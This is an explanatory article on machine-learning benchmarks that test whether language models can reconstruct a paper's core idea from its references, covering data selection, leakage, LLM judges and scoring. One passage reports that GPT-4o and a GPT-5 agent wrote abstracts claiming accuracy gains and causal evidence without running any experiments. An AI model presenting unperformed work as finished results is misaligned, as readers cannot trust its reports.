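# Reconstructing the core idea of machine learning papers from their cited references

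## What does it mean to reconstruct a paper's idea from its references?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to produce new text. Researchers have used such models to suggest research ideas for several years, and they have built benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) to measure how good the suggestions are. Some of these benchmarks use published papers, most often in machine learning. The researchers hide a paper from the model and show it only earlier papers that the hidden paper cites. The model then proposes one or more research ideas, and the researchers check whether any of them resembles the idea in the hidden paper.

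The *target paper* is the hidden paper used to check the model's reconstruction. The *input references* are the cited papers that the model reads, usually as titles and abstracts or as short summaries.

The test rests on a simple view of research, in which new work grows out of a combination of older work. *GIANTS* (He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this view to split discovery into two steps: choosing which earlier papers to build on, and combining them into something new. The benchmark covers only the second step. It assumes that the right papers have already been chosen, and tests whether a model can predict the idea that came next. This is much easier than starting research from scratch, because someone who knew the target paper picked its references, and a few well-chosen titles can hint strongly at what connects them.

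The benchmarks differ in how much the model reads and how much it has to write. He-Yueya and colleagues supply summaries of two earlier papers and ask for one "insight", which they define as a concise description of a paper's main methodological or empirical advance. They compare this to compression, where the model has to rebuild the target paper's core from a very lossy version of it, the two summaries. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Idea Bench 2025*, supply the target paper's topic and material from five papers that inspired it, and ask for a motivation and a plan for experiments. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, supply every reference they can recover that was published before the target paper, leaving out those without a date, and ask for five distinct hypotheses.

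### Memory, leakage and the judge

The test makes sense only if the answer was not in the model's training data. A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training data ends, as stated by its developer or estimated by others. Benchmark builders therefore look for target papers that came out after the cutoff. Qiu and colleagues used October 2023, the cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4o, as their threshold. Such a threshold quickly becomes outdated. The training data of a model with a mid-2025 cutoff could include every paper in their collection.

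*Contamination* means that the model's training data includes the target paper or text about it. A contaminated model may recall the paper's idea when it appears to be working it out from the references.

*Prompt leakage* occurs when the material researchers show the model contains information about the target paper, for instance when a reference written later describes it. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from what the model learned about the paper in training, because filtering the references by date can stop prompt leakage but does not change what is already stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

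Scoring a proposed idea requires judging whether it matches the target paper's idea, even if the two are worded differently. Because there are thousands of ideas to compare, researchers use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads both and rates how closely they agree.

### A worked example

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, print one case in full. PreScience is a collection of recent AI papers on which they test several kinds of scientific forecasting, and in one of its tasks the model has to write the title and abstract of a future paper from its most influential references. The target paper here, dated 26 September 2025, is *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. It has six input references:

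- *SQuAD* (2016), a set of more than 100,000 questions for testing reading comprehension
- *CREPE* (2022), on questions that contain a false presupposition
- *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023)
- *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023), on finding truths in the hidden states of over-confident models
- *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), on linear structure in the way models represent true and false statements
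- *RepLiQA* (2024), a question-answering dataset built on reference texts that models have not seen

Language models often give confident answers to questions that the supplied text does not answer. The target paper proposes detecting such questions from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A "direction" is a fixed pattern in those numbers that can be present to a greater or lesser degree. The method adds candidate directions to the activations as the model runs, measures how much each one changes the model's tendency to decline to answer, and uses those measurements to select one. The unanswerability score for a new question is how far the activations point along the chosen direction. The paper reports that, on two openly available models and four question-answering benchmarks, this method transfers from one dataset to another better than methods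 based on prompts or trained classifiers. Adding or removing the direction also controls whether the model declines.

In hindsight, one can trace a path from the references to this idea. *The Geometry of Truth* describes linear structure in how models represent truth and falsehood, *The Curious Case* suggests looking for unanswerability in hidden states, and the datasets supply test questions. The remaining step is to suppose that unanswerability has its own direction, which can be used both to read the model's hidden states and to steer the model.

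GPT-4o missed this. It proposed a "unified framework" for question answering that sorts questions into answerable, unanswerable and falsely presupposing ones, then corrects the false presuppositions. Work on how models represent truth appears in its abstract only as something that "informed" the framework. The proposal has the right subject and the wrong mechanism, and most of it reads like *CREPE* and *SQuAD* joined together. It received 4 out of 10 on LACER, the similarity score that Ajith and colleagues obtain from an LLM judge after showing it graded examples. (By coincidence GPT-4o named its framework PreScience.)

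The second attempt came from an agent, a language model that can call tools over several rounds before it answers. It ran on GPT-5, a later OpenAI model with a cutoff of 30 September 2024, almost a year before the target paper appeared. The attempt was titled *Answerability Directions: Probing and Steering LLMs to Abstain in Context-Conditional Question Answering*. According to its abstract, models carry an approximately linear representation of answerability even while they give an unsupported answer, and a simple probe can read it across datasets. The abstract adds that intervening along this direction moves the model from making things up to abstaining. This is the target paper's central idea, and the attempt scored 9. Some details differ. The agent's version looks for the signal at the first word the model produces, gives false presuppositions a larger part, and adds a gate that blocks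 unsupported answers. It also takes the direction from a trained probe, whereas the target paper's direction was chosen by its effect on the model's behaviour.

Unlike GPT-4o, the agent could search earlier papers by meaning, open a paper, list an author's recent work and list a paper's references, over at most ten rounds. Ajith and colleagues filtered every search result to remove the target paper, anything published on or after the target's date, any paper with the same title, and any whose abstract shared 50 or more consecutive characters with the target's. The two attempts differ in both the model and the access to literature, so we cannot tell from them which difference produced the better idea.

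It is also a flattering example, chosen by the authors. Over the whole test the agent averages 5.86 and GPT-4o 4.71, so the 4 is fairly ordinary and the 9 is far from typical. Ajith and colleagues also scored a baseline that returns a randomly chosen input reference as the "idea", and it averages 4.31. A score of 4 therefore shows little more than that the proposal was on roughly the right topic.

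Both models wrote their abstracts as if reporting finished work. GPT-4o claimed improved accuracy on several datasets, and the agent claimed causal evidence, although neither ran any experiments. The judge compares the proposed contribution with the published one, and the score does not depend on whether the claimed results would hold up.

### Why a published paper makes a useful yardstick

The obvious way to assess a research idea is to ask experts whether it is new and worth doing, but this is expensive. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, to compare an idea-generating system with human specialists. Qiu and colleagues point out that the cost rises with the number of ideas, which makes it hard to repeat such a study for each new model.

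Language models can rate ideas cheaply, but it is unclear how reliable their ratings are. Qiu and colleagues call a model's ability to judge abstract qualities such as novelty or feasibility "questionable" when it has nothing to compare the idea with. They also cite a warning from the paper on AI-Researcher, another idea-generating system, that language models give inconsistent results when they score ideas directly.

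When a published paper is available for comparison, the judge only has to decide whether an idea is the same as the paper's, rather than whether it is good, and people can check that decision against their own reading. Every new model is also scored against the same answers. Researchers have already written many such papers, and He-Yueya and colleagues assembled about 17,000 examples from them. That is enough for training as well as testing, and they used the similarity score as the reward for training a small model on the task.

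The drawback is that a good idea nobody published gets a low score. He-Yueya and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the published insight "just one of many possible subsequent ideas", and use it because they can measure against it. Two competent researchers given the same six papers might well write two different papers. So a match is fairly strong evidence that the model found a real research idea, provided that it had no access to the answer, but a miss is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

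### Where the test came from

Attempts to mine the literature for hypotheses predate language models. In 1986 Don Swanson proposed what became known as literature-based discovery. If some papers link concept A to B, and others link B to C, then a link between A and C is a candidate hypothesis, even if nobody has written about the two together. Much of the later work looked for such pairs, often a drug and a disease, but a pair of terms can express very little of a research idea.

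Wang, Downey and colleagues (2023) moved from pairs to sentences in *SciMON*. They took 67,408 papers on language processing and used software to split each abstract into background and proposed idea. A model received the background and a "seed term" to focus on, and had to write a sentence describing a new idea, with the real paper's sentence as the ground truth. *SciMON* already had several features of the current benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested on papers from 2022 with models trained on earlier data. They also checked by hand whether GPT-4 could complete details of the test papers from memory, and found no sign that it could. In one variant, they drew inspirations from the titles of papers that the target paper cites. They considered it a strong assumption that a user could provide these, whereas the later benchmarks make the cited papers the whole input.

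The seed term came from the target paper, so it told the model roughly what the idea was about. Wang and colleagues defended this as a stand-in for a person's guidance, and they checked their test set by hand to make sure that the input did not trivially give away the answer. GPT-4 still did poorly. When NLP specialists compared its ideas with the real ones, they found the real idea significantly more technical and more novel in 85% of comparisons. In the other 15%, the real idea was ambiguous or lacked context, so those cases are weak evidence in GPT-4's favor. Automatic measures of textual similarity could not replace the specialists' judgment, since they ranked GPT-4 below a much weaker model that people liked less, partly because GPT-4 wrote longer answers.

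*IdeaBench* (2024) made the references the input. Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues (KDD 2025) collected 2,374 influential biomedical papers and the 29,408 works they cite. They told a model to act as a researcher in the relevant field, showed it the titles and abstracts of the references, and asked for new ideas. The target paper's idea was used mainly for comparison in the scoring. GPT-4o ranked it against the generated ideas on a quality such as novelty or feasibility, and the ranking determined an "Insight Score".

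*FlowPIE* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, gives the score for each paper as (r − 1)/n, where n is the number of generated ideas and r is the real idea's rank. The score is 0 if the real idea comes first and 1 if all the generated ideas beat it. A model can therefore do well with ideas that have little in common with the paper's, as long as GPT-4o prefers them. Guo and colleagues also measured similarity, but their main finding is about quality. The models did well on novelty but often struggled to produce feasible ideas.

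Qiu and colleagues built AI Idea Bench 2025 partly in reply. They objected that titles and abstracts leave out the motivation and the experimental steps, and that many earlier collections ignored when a model's training data ended. Other teams have since adapted the design for machine learning papers in GIANTS, PreScience, Reconstruction and *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), a dataset that traces prominent conference papers back to their key predecessors. These newer collections have largely replaced IdeaBench for testing whether a model can recover a specific idea, though *FlowPIE* (March 2026) still uses it alongside AI Idea Bench 2025. Outside AI, *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recover published hypotheses in twelve scientific disciplines.

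## Which papers and references do the benchmarks use?

The five machine learning benchmarks differ most in how much they narrow the search before the model starts. AI Idea Bench 2025 gives the model a research topic and five hand-picked papers. Reconstruction gives it the whole bibliography, and the model has to work out which entries matter. The table orders the benchmarks from most help to least, but the order of the middle three is a judgement call because two well-chosen papers can help more than ten loosely chosen ones.

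| Benchmark | Target papers | Input references | Who picked the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Idea Bench 2025 | 3,495 papers from eight AI conferences | Five, plus a stated topic | DeepSeek V3 listed ten, two researchers kept five |
| GIANTS | 17,839 arXiv papers from eight fields, 7,504 of them for testing | Two | gemini-2.5-flash |
| *Sci-Reasoning* | 3,819 conference papers, 77 of them for the idea test | 5 to 10 | GPT-5 |
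| PreScience | 97,820 arXiv papers on AI, 52,836 of them for testing | 1 to 10, about three on average | A label for "influential" references |
| Reconstruction | 120 ICML 2026 papers, plus 523 from Nature-family journals | Every earlier reference with a known date, at least three | The target paper's own authors |

### A topic and five papers

To build AI Idea Bench 2025, Qiu and colleagues gave the text of each target paper to the language model DeepSeek V3, which listed the ten works the paper cited most often. Two experienced researchers then kept the five from each list that they considered "feasible and reasonable" as sources. They had almost 35,000 candidates to review across the dataset, so they probably didn't spend long on each.

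The tested model gets the target paper's topic and a summary of the motivation and experimental steps of each of the five papers. Qiu and colleagues removed the names of methods from what they extracted from the target paper, but the topic can still reveal a great deal. In one of their examples, *MuseChat: A Conversational Music Recommendation System for Videos*, the topic is "a conversational music recommendation system for videos", which is the title without the product's name. A reader can guess from this most of the motivation in their summary, which is that existing systems match music to a video's content but ignore the user's preferences, and that a dialogue with the user would fix this.

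The references contribute much less in this case. The five references are a large collection of labelled videos, a model for classifying audio, and three papers on contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones. Judging by their titles, none is about recommendation or conversation. AI-Researcher, one of the four systems that Qiu and colleagues tested, proposed a recommender that uses back-and-forth dialogue to turn a person's impressions of music into searches. This proposal overlaps with the target paper, but much of the overlap was already in the topic.

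### Two papers and the link between them

GIANTS has no stated topic. He-Yueya and colleagues collected papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without peer review, and kept only those with at least two citations to filter out papers of little substance. They gave each PDF to gemini-2.5-flash, one of Google's smaller models, and told it to find two cited papers whose ideas the target paper combines "in a synergistic way" and to explain the synergy. A larger Google model, gemini-3-pro, then rewrote the explanation to remove any mention of the target paper. The judge scores each proposal against this rewritten text as the reference answer.

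He-Yueya and colleagues call this answer the paper's "core insight", but they tell gemini-2.5-flash that the link between the two papers "does not need to be the main insight or methodology of the paper" and could be a technique or a design choice. Suppose a paper's main contribution is a mathematical proof, but one of its experiments uses a training trick from paper A and a way of building datasets from paper B. Gemini could follow its instructions and return A and B, and the experimental design would go into the benchmark as the paper's core insight.

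The label is probably right for many papers, because a model that looks for a striking combination will often find the paper's main idea. But He-Yueya and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. They ran two small studies with human raters, one on whether people agree with the judge's similarity scores and one on how clear and complex the generated ideas are. Neither study compared the extracted insights with the papers they came from.

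Their own example, AlphaGo, shows how much a pair of input papers can leave out. AlphaGo is the program that beat leading human players at Go. One input paper covers deep neural networks, the other covers learning through self-play, and the insight combines the two. AlphaGo also depended on a method for searching ahead through possible moves, which neither input paper supplies and the insight omits.

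The rewriting step also brings the answer closer to the input. When gemini-3-pro rewrote the explanation, its prompt included summaries of the two earlier papers, and the tested model reads only summaries of those papers. The answer therefore describes how the two papers fit together. A good score on GIANTS is best read as evidence that the tested model found a link that the target paper used, though the paper may not be known for that link.

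### Predecessors and influential references

*Sci-Reasoning* uses a longer list of input references and a stricter rule for choosing them. GPT-5 read the full text of each target paper and picked the predecessors that led directly to its main innovation, considering the wording around each citation and how often it recurred. *Sci-Reasoning* describes lists of five to ten predecessors, but its published prompt asks for five to seven. For each candidate, GPT-5 had to ask, "Without this prior work, would the current paper's core idea exist?" It had to leave out generic tools, standard baselines and famous works that everyone cites. It also gave each predecessor a role, such as "inspiration", or "gap identification" for a paper whose failures motivated the new one.

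The team checked GPT-5 on 77 papers for which they had correct lists of predecessors, and it found 89.73% of those predecessors. This figure is recall, so it does not count any wrong predecessors that the model added. GPT-5-mini found only 68.53% on the same papers, and would have left nearly a third of the predecessors out of the dataset.

Ajith and colleagues use a looser filter for PreScience. They keep the references that count as "influential", meaning especially central to the citing paper's contribution, and show the model their titles and abstracts. They drop papers with no influential references and papers with more than ten. The average is 3.08 references per paper, but the median in the test set is two, so at least half of the test papers come with only one or two. The example about unanswerable questions had six, which is unusually many. Unlike GIANTS, PreScience does not use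 a model to find papers that jointly produce the target's idea, but which references count as central still depends on what the target's contribution turned out to be.

### A whole bibliography

Chen and colleagues try to avoid this kind of selection altogether. They stress that their models see only the target paper's own bibliography, not a "curated inspiration set". They assemble the bibliography from three databases of scholarly literature and, when available, the paper's PDF, then look up each entry's title, abstract and date.

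Their machine learning papers come from the 168 orals at ICML 2026, one of the field's main conferences, which reserves oral talks for a small share of its accepted papers. They excluded 24 papers whose titles they could not match to a database record, 18 with fewer than three references that they could identify and date to before the target paper, and one with no usable publication date. They dropped five of the remaining 125 because at least one of their four strongest models returned fewer than the required five hypotheses, leaving 120.

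Most of these losses come from gaps in the databases, so there is no obvious reason why they should affect easy or difficult papers more. The final five are a little more worrying because the models' behavior removed them, but they are too few to change much. The gaps also make "whole bibliography" an approximation, since a paper needs only three usable references to stay in, however many it cites.

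The cutoff at the target paper's publication date guards against prompt leakage. So does giving each reference an anonymous label such as "ref-001" and leaving out its venue, because details like the venue could identify the target paper.

Both rules help, but each has a weakness. The labels hide little from a model trained on the literature, because the titles and abstracts remain and a title is usually enough to recognize a paper. For the date rule, Chen and colleagues use the publication date, though their contamination analysis uses the earliest date on which each paper was public. These dates can be far apart for a journal article that first circulated as a preprint. If another group reads the preprint and publishes a response before the journal version comes out, the article can legitimately cite that response, whose abstract discusses the target's idea. An earlier paper by the same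 team on the first half of the same project would also pass the date rule.

### What a reference list gives away

Even a perfect date filter would leave a more basic problem, because authors compile their bibliography after they have the idea. Before that, a researcher can read anything in the literature, and nothing marks the papers that will turn out to matter. Once she has the idea, she cites its closest alternatives, the datasets she tested it on, the tools she used to build it, and work that explains a result she didn't expect. A reviewer may ask for two more references. These papers can all predate the target paper and pass the filter, even though she cited them because of the idea.

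*Sci-Reasoning* has a good example in Andes, a system for running language models on behalf of many users at once. Earlier systems of this kind tried to produce as much text per second as possible. Andes schedules the work so that each user's text starts promptly and then arrives at a steady, readable pace. GPT-5 picked five predecessors:

- vLLM and SGLang, two efficient systems for running language models
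- InferLine, which schedules machine learning requests to meet deadlines
- Pensieve and BOLA, which adjust the quality of online video so that playback starts quickly and stays smooth

Andes cites two papers on video streaming only because it draws an analogy between video streaming and chatbots. Thinking to look at video was probably the difficult step. A model given the reference list can skip that step and only needs to work out how smooth video playback relates to chatbots.

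One can write the effect down with Bayes' rule. Consider how probable an idea is, given all the earlier literature and a particular reference list:

P(idea | literature, list) ∝ P(idea | literature) × P(list | idea, literature)

The first factor on the right is the forecast that a well-read researcher could make at the time. The second is the probability that someone with this idea would cite these papers. A model with only a modest grasp of the first factor can still do well on the second by thinking of candidate ideas and checking which of them would explain the list. This takes knowledge of the field, but it is closer to inferring an existing idea than to inventing a new one. Chen and colleagues explicitly ask for this inference at one stage of their experiments, where several models compare hypotheses and are told to vote for the one that better fits the "latent research idea implied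 by that bibliography".

Selecting references after seeing the answer adds a third factor, the probability that a reader who knows the idea would pick these entries from the full list. A bibliography of 50 papers contains 1,225 possible pairs. GIANTS supplies only the pair that gemini-2.5-flash chose after reading the finished paper, so the model being tested can infer that the two papers combine into something. With a full bibliography, the model has to find those two papers among the background citations, with no indication of which entries produced the idea. But it also gets information about datasets, competing work and tools that a short list omits.

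The short lists also give a model the authors' published account of how the idea arose. An introduction usually presents the new idea as the answer to a gap in earlier work, and GPT-5 looked for phrases such as "inspired by" and "addresses the limitation of" when it picked predecessors. *Sci-Reasoning* acknowledges that published papers are polished narratives, which may leave out failed experiments, abandoned hypotheses and luck.

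PreScience (Ajith et al.) measures how much the references contribute by copying a randomly chosen input reference unchanged and scoring it against the target paper. The reference averages a LACER score of 4.31, while a random paper from the target's arXiv category averages only 1.27. Some of this roughly three-point gap comes from shared subject matter, which any test of this kind has to supply in some form.

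The other measurement comes from a separate task, in which a system sees the names of a target paper's authors and has to predict which earlier papers will be its influential references. Ajith and colleagues report R-precision. If a paper has three influential references, this is the share of the system's top three guesses that are correct. The two best systems were a GPT-5 agent that could search the literature, which scored 0.07 on a random sample of 500 papers, and a program that spent up to 12 hours devising and testing its own ranking methods, which scored 0.06. These scores amount to about one correct guess in fifteen. The best systems tested could therefore rarely identify the kind of references that all five benchmarks provide, although their wrong guesses were not necessarily bad choices, because the same team could have built good work on many other papers.

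There is a reasonable case for giving the model the references it needs, because this tests whether it can combine ideas at all. He-Yueya and colleagues left the search for papers out of GIANTS to isolate that ability. Supervisors do something similar when they suggest that a student read two papers together. The student still has work to do, but most people would give the supervisor part of the credit for the result. Models in these benchmarks get even more help, because the references are chosen with knowledge of the finished paper.

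A cleaner test would use a reading list compiled by someone who knew the field and the date but not the idea. Bo Jiang's *HindSight* (2026) partly meets this standard. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the model works from literature published before a cutoff date, and the scoring compares its ideas with papers that appeared afterwards. Because there is no single target paper, no bibliography can reveal the idea, but the test also doesn't measure whether a model can reach one specific idea.

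### Only papers that succeeded

The builders also select their target papers, mostly for success. *Sci-Reasoning* covers only orals and spotlights (a second tier of highlighted papers) from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2023 and 2025, which the team estimates are the top 1 to 5% of submissions. Qiu and colleagues took the top 2% of ICLR 2025 and the highlighted papers from four other conferences, but they also admitted ordinary long papers from three language processing conferences. PreScience comes closest to the field's everyday output. Any paper from six arXiv categories is eligible if it has one to ten influential references, whether or not a conference accepted it.

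It is hard to say whether this raises or lowers the scores. Conference committees may favor surprising ideas, which are difficult to guess. They may also favor ideas that fix a gap already named in earlier work, and those should be easier. Comparing orals with rejected papers from the same conference would help settle the question. The kind of contribution matters too. The *Sci-Reasoning* team excluded benchmark, dataset, survey and position papers, so its collection provides little evidence about whether a model can recognize that a field needs a new dataset.

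When several target papers shared the same two input references, He-Yueya and colleagues kept only the most cited one in GIANTS, to favor influential insights. If a model exactly reproduced the idea of a discarded paper, the judge would still score it by its similarity to the most cited paper's idea. Citations also depend on factors other than the quality of the idea, such as a paper's age or its authors' reputation.

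Researchers also seldom publish the ideas they tried and dropped, so the benchmarks cannot be used to distinguish an approach that several groups have abandoned from a promising one that nobody has tried. The benchmarks contain no pairs of ideas that looked equally good beforehand, one of which failed, so they cannot test whether a model would have chosen the right one. Working researchers spend a lot of time on that choice.

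For some target papers, the published idea includes an experimental result. One case study in *Sci-Reasoning* concerns flow matching, which trains a network to generate images by moving random noise step by step towards realistic data. The network's training targets are themselves noisy. One predecessor proposed that this noise makes the trained models produce new images instead of copies of their training data. Another gave formulas for exact, noise-free targets. The target paper, an oral at NeurIPS 2025, trained models on the exact targets and found that they did as well or better, so the noise was not the main reason the models produce new images.

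With both predecessors on the list, the experiment is fairly easy to think of. Its outcome is harder to predict, because even the authors could not be sure of it until they ran the experiment. A model could propose the same test but expect the noise to matter, and so form a hypothesis that contradicts the paper's main claim.

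## How is a proposed idea compared with the published one?

Whether a partly correct idea gets credit depends on the scoring rule. *Sci-Reasoning* uses an LLM judge, which considers whether the proposed idea addresses the same core problem as the target paper, takes a similar approach, and would lead to a similar contribution if fully developed. If a model proposes the flow-matching experiment but predicts the wrong outcome, it matches the paper's problem and approach but gets the main claim backwards. A judge could reasonably decide either way on the contribution, but must still return a single yes or no. A ten-point scale would allow partial credit.

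The benchmarks also differ in which part of the target paper they give the judge. None gives the judge the whole paper, so a proposal that matches a secondary result in the body can count as a miss.

| Benchmark | What the judge reads of the target paper | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Idea Bench 2025 | Summaries of its motivation and experimental plan | DeepSeek V3 | A choice among four options, and ratings from 1 to 5 |
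| GIANTS | A rewritten statement of how it combines two earlier papers | gemini-3-pro | Similarity score from 1 to 10 |
| PreScience | Title and abstract | GPT-5 | LACER, from 1 to 10 |
| *Sci-Reasoning* | Title and a statement of its contribution | GPT-5.2 | Yes or no for each of ten ideas, giving Hit@10 |
| Reconstruction | Title and abstract | The other models under test | Yes or no for each of five hypotheses, giving Match rate and success@5 |

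### Choosing among four options

Qiu and colleagues use a multiple-choice test, which avoids having to set a threshold for similarity. DeepSeek V3 reads a proposed idea and picks the closest of four options. One option comes from the target paper, two come from the input references most similar to the target paper, and the last comes from the paper most similar to all the target papers in the dataset. The test runs once on motivations and once on experimental plans.

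Two of the wrong answers are therefore papers that the tested system has just read about. Qiu and colleagues use them to test whether a system can propose an idea that goes beyond its input, since an idea that only restates a reference should lead the judge to choose a wrong option.

A system submits several ideas and passes if any of them leads the judge to the right option. If r_j is the option that the judge picks for idea j, the score for one target paper is

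S = 1 if the correct option is among r_1, …, r_n, and S = 0 otherwise.

If the judge picked at random, each idea would miss with probability 3/4. A system would pass unless all n of its ideas missed, so its chance of passing would be 1 − (3/4)^n. Qiu and colleagues generated two ideas per system for each paper, so random picks would pass 43.75% of the time. The four systems they tested passed between 50.9% and 61.1% of the time on motivations. On experimental plans, which only three of the systems produced in enough detail to score, the pass rates were 37.8% to 46.1%, about what random picks would give.

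The 43.75% is only a rough baseline. It assumes the two picks are independent, but both ideas come from the same system with the same topic and references, so they will often resemble each other. If the judge always picked the same option for both, random picks would succeed only 25% of the time. The baseline also assumes all four options are equally attractive. If the judge can rule out the last option because it concerns a different subject, random picks among the other three succeed 1 − (2/3)^2, or 56%, of the time.

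The tested system is given the target paper's topic, so even an idea that only elaborates on the topic will tend to resemble the right option, but the references make the idea more like the wrong ones. We can't tell from the formula which effect is stronger. A better baseline would submit the topic alone as the "idea" and count how often the judge picks the target paper.

### Rating the resemblance

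Qiu and colleagues also have DeepSeek V3 rate how closely each idea resembles the target paper, and they keep the highest rating:

score = max over j of F(idea j, target paper)

Their formula gives F a range of 0 to 5, but their prompts set the judge's scale at 1 to 5. For motivations, a 3 means that the proposed and published motivations share a problem domain but approach it differently. The prompt's example is two motivations about mitigating climate change, one through policy and the other through technology. A 4 requires the same problem and theory, with minor differences in scope, and a 5 requires an identical problem, theory and context.

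By this rubric, any idea on the right topic should get about a 3, but DeepSeek V3 seems to be stricter. It gave each system's ideas an average of at least 4.97 out of 5 for topic, but three of the four systems averaged slightly under 3 on motivation, even though only the better of two ideas counted.

Keeping the best rating also rewards extra attempts. If each idea has an even chance of getting a 2 or a 4, a system that submits one idea will average 3, and a system that submits two will average 3.5, although its ideas are no better. The comparison is fair when every system submits two ideas, but the scores aren't comparable with those from a benchmark that allows only one.

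An idea that closely resembles the target paper may not be rated highly by the same judge. In a second contest, Qiu and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 compare the systems' ideas in pairs on qualities such as novelty, significance and feasibility. AI-Scientist, whose ideas most resembled the target papers, came third of the four systems, and AI-Researcher came first.

In GIANTS, the judge scores each insight from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the published one. He-Yueya and colleagues interpret an average slightly below 5 as a sign that the insights are on the right topic but miss the core contribution or its technical detail. A judge needs guidance to use this scale consistently, because "6 out of 10" has no obvious meaning as a measure of similarity between research ideas.

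LACER supplies that guidance with graded examples, and Ajith and colleagues found a way to build them without asking people to grade anything:

1. For a given target paper, they take the influential reference whose abstract is in the middle of the pack for overlap with the target's abstract, counted in shared runs of words. This is the example of a 1, meaning related but clearly distinct.
2. They take a paraphrase of the target's abstract as the example of a 10.
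3. GPT-5 writes a title and abstract for each score from 2 to 9. It changes one aspect at a time, such as the type of contribution, the model architecture or the task, so that the examples move gradually from the reference to the paraphrase.
4. They put five such sequences into the judge's prompt, so the judge sees 50 graded examples before it rates a new proposal.

They also tried references with more or less overlap, or chosen at random, as the example of a 1, and the judgments barely changed.

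Paraphrases of the target abstracts average 10.00, as intended. Copied references average 4.31, although the examples give a typical influential reference a score of 1. The judge seems to give its lowest scores only to papers on other subjects. Most of the useful range therefore lies between 4.31 and 10, and the GPT-5 agent's average of 5.86 is only 27% of the way from the copied references to the paraphrases.

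LACER replaced an earlier metric called FacetScore, which split each abstract into purpose, mechanism, evaluation and type of contribution, had a language model compare the parts on a five-point scale, and averaged the results. Ajith and colleagues dropped FacetScore because it agreed significantly less well with human judgments than LACER's single overall score.

### Counting the matches

The other two benchmarks use yes/no decisions, which leaves the question of how to add them up. In Reconstruction, a model proposes five hypotheses for each target paper, and a judge marks each one as a match (1) or not (0). The Match rate for the paper is

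(m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4 + m_5) / 5

Chen and colleagues average this over the papers in a field, then over the judges. Their overall figure weights the six fields equally, regardless of how many papers each contains. Success@5 is the share of papers for which at least one of the five hypotheses matches.

The two measures can give very different pictures of the same number of matches. Suppose two models each propose five hypotheses for each of ten papers:

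| | Matches | Match rate | Success@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | One in five on every paper | 10 of 50, or 20% | 10 of 10, or 100% |
| Model B | Five in five on two papers, none on the other eight | 10 of 50, or 20% | 2 of 10, or 20% |

A researcher willing to read five suggestions per problem would much prefer model A, because its list always includes the published idea. A researcher who reads only one suggestion would do equally well with either model, assuming the matches fall at random on model A's lists, because model B is more consistent when it succeeds.

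Match rate also penalizes variety. Chen and colleagues ask for five *distinct* hypotheses, but a target paper usually has one main idea. If the five hypotheses really are different and the judge is strict, only one can match, so the Match rate cannot go much above 20%. A higher rate means either that several hypotheses are versions of the same idea or that the judge accepts fairly loose matches. The highest rate Chen and colleagues report, from several models working together on one field, is 41.6%, or about two of every five hypotheses.

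Hit@k depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each idea had an independent 10% chance of matching, Hit@5 would be 41% and Hit@10 would be 65%. Ideas from one model are not independent, so the gain from extra attempts is usually smaller. Hit@k alone also doesn't determine the Match rate. A Hit@10 of 50% is compatible with a Match rate of 5%, if each paper with a hit has exactly one matching idea, or 50%, if all ten ideas match whenever any does.

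*Sci-Reasoning* calls its Hit@10 a conservative estimate, because an idea that misses the published one may still be valid. That is a fair point about the quality of the ideas, but Hit@10 is a fairly generous measure of how often a model recovers the published idea. The model gets ten attempts, and the judge's prompt defines a match as ideas that are "substantially aligned in their core direction", not identical in every detail.

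### Do people agree with the judges?

He-Yueya and colleagues tested their judge on 30 pairs of insights. One insight in each pair came from the small model Qwen3-4B and the other from GIANTS-4B, the version they trained on the task. Two computer science PhD students rated all 60 insights on the judge's scale. The Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the students' average was 0.761, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. So the judge and the students broadly agreed on which insights were closer to the published ones.

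With only sixty ratings, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.63 to 0.85 for the true correlation, which covers both a mediocre judge and a very good one. The insights also came from two 4-billion-parameter models, so the study provides less evidence about how the judge handles a large model's proposals. Finally, the correlation would be the same if the judge scored every insight two points higher than the students did, but an average of 5 from the judge would then correspond to a 3 from the students.

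For LACER, five of PreScience's authors ranked candidate abstracts by similarity to a target paper's abstract. They ranked ten candidates for each of ten target papers, with ties allowed. Some candidates were abstracts of the target's influential references, and four language models generated the others. The team developed its metrics on a separate set of rankings, so it did not tune LACER on the reported ones.

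Ajith and colleagues measure agreement on 250 expert rankings with Kendall's τ_b. This takes every pair of candidates and compares how often two rankings put them in the same order with how often they disagree, with an adjustment for ties. Their results are:

- 0.57 and 0.53 for LACER and for agreement between the human annotators
- 0.40 for BERTScore
- 0.35 for ASPIRE, another automatic measure of similarity between papers
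- 0.27 for ROUGE-L

The top two figures are close, but it is not clear which is the human one. The sentence that gives them names LACER first and then reads "0.57 vs. 0.53", which suggests 0.57 for LACER. But the same sentence has LACER "approaching" human agreement, which suggests that the human figure is higher. The text of the appendix on validation has no numbers to settle this.

Ignoring ties, a τ_b of 0.57 means that two rankings order about 78% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. The experts themselves therefore disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs, which limits how well any automatic judge can match them. For ROUGE-L, agreement is about 63%. Averaging over thousands of papers reduces the effect of random errors, but systematic errors remain.

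The annotators designed the benchmark, so they had a stake in the result. The candidate abstracts came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Distinguishing a good proposal from a very good one is probably harder than ranking those abstracts.

Neither study tests whether people would draw the line between a match and a non-match where the yes/no benchmarks do. *Sci-Reasoning* describes human checks on its lists of predecessors but none on its match decisions. Chen and colleagues have several models judge each hypothesis and report how much the judges differ, but their scoring protocol involves no human raters. Using several models limits the influence of one unusual judge, but it would not reveal whether all the judges are more generous than a working researcher.

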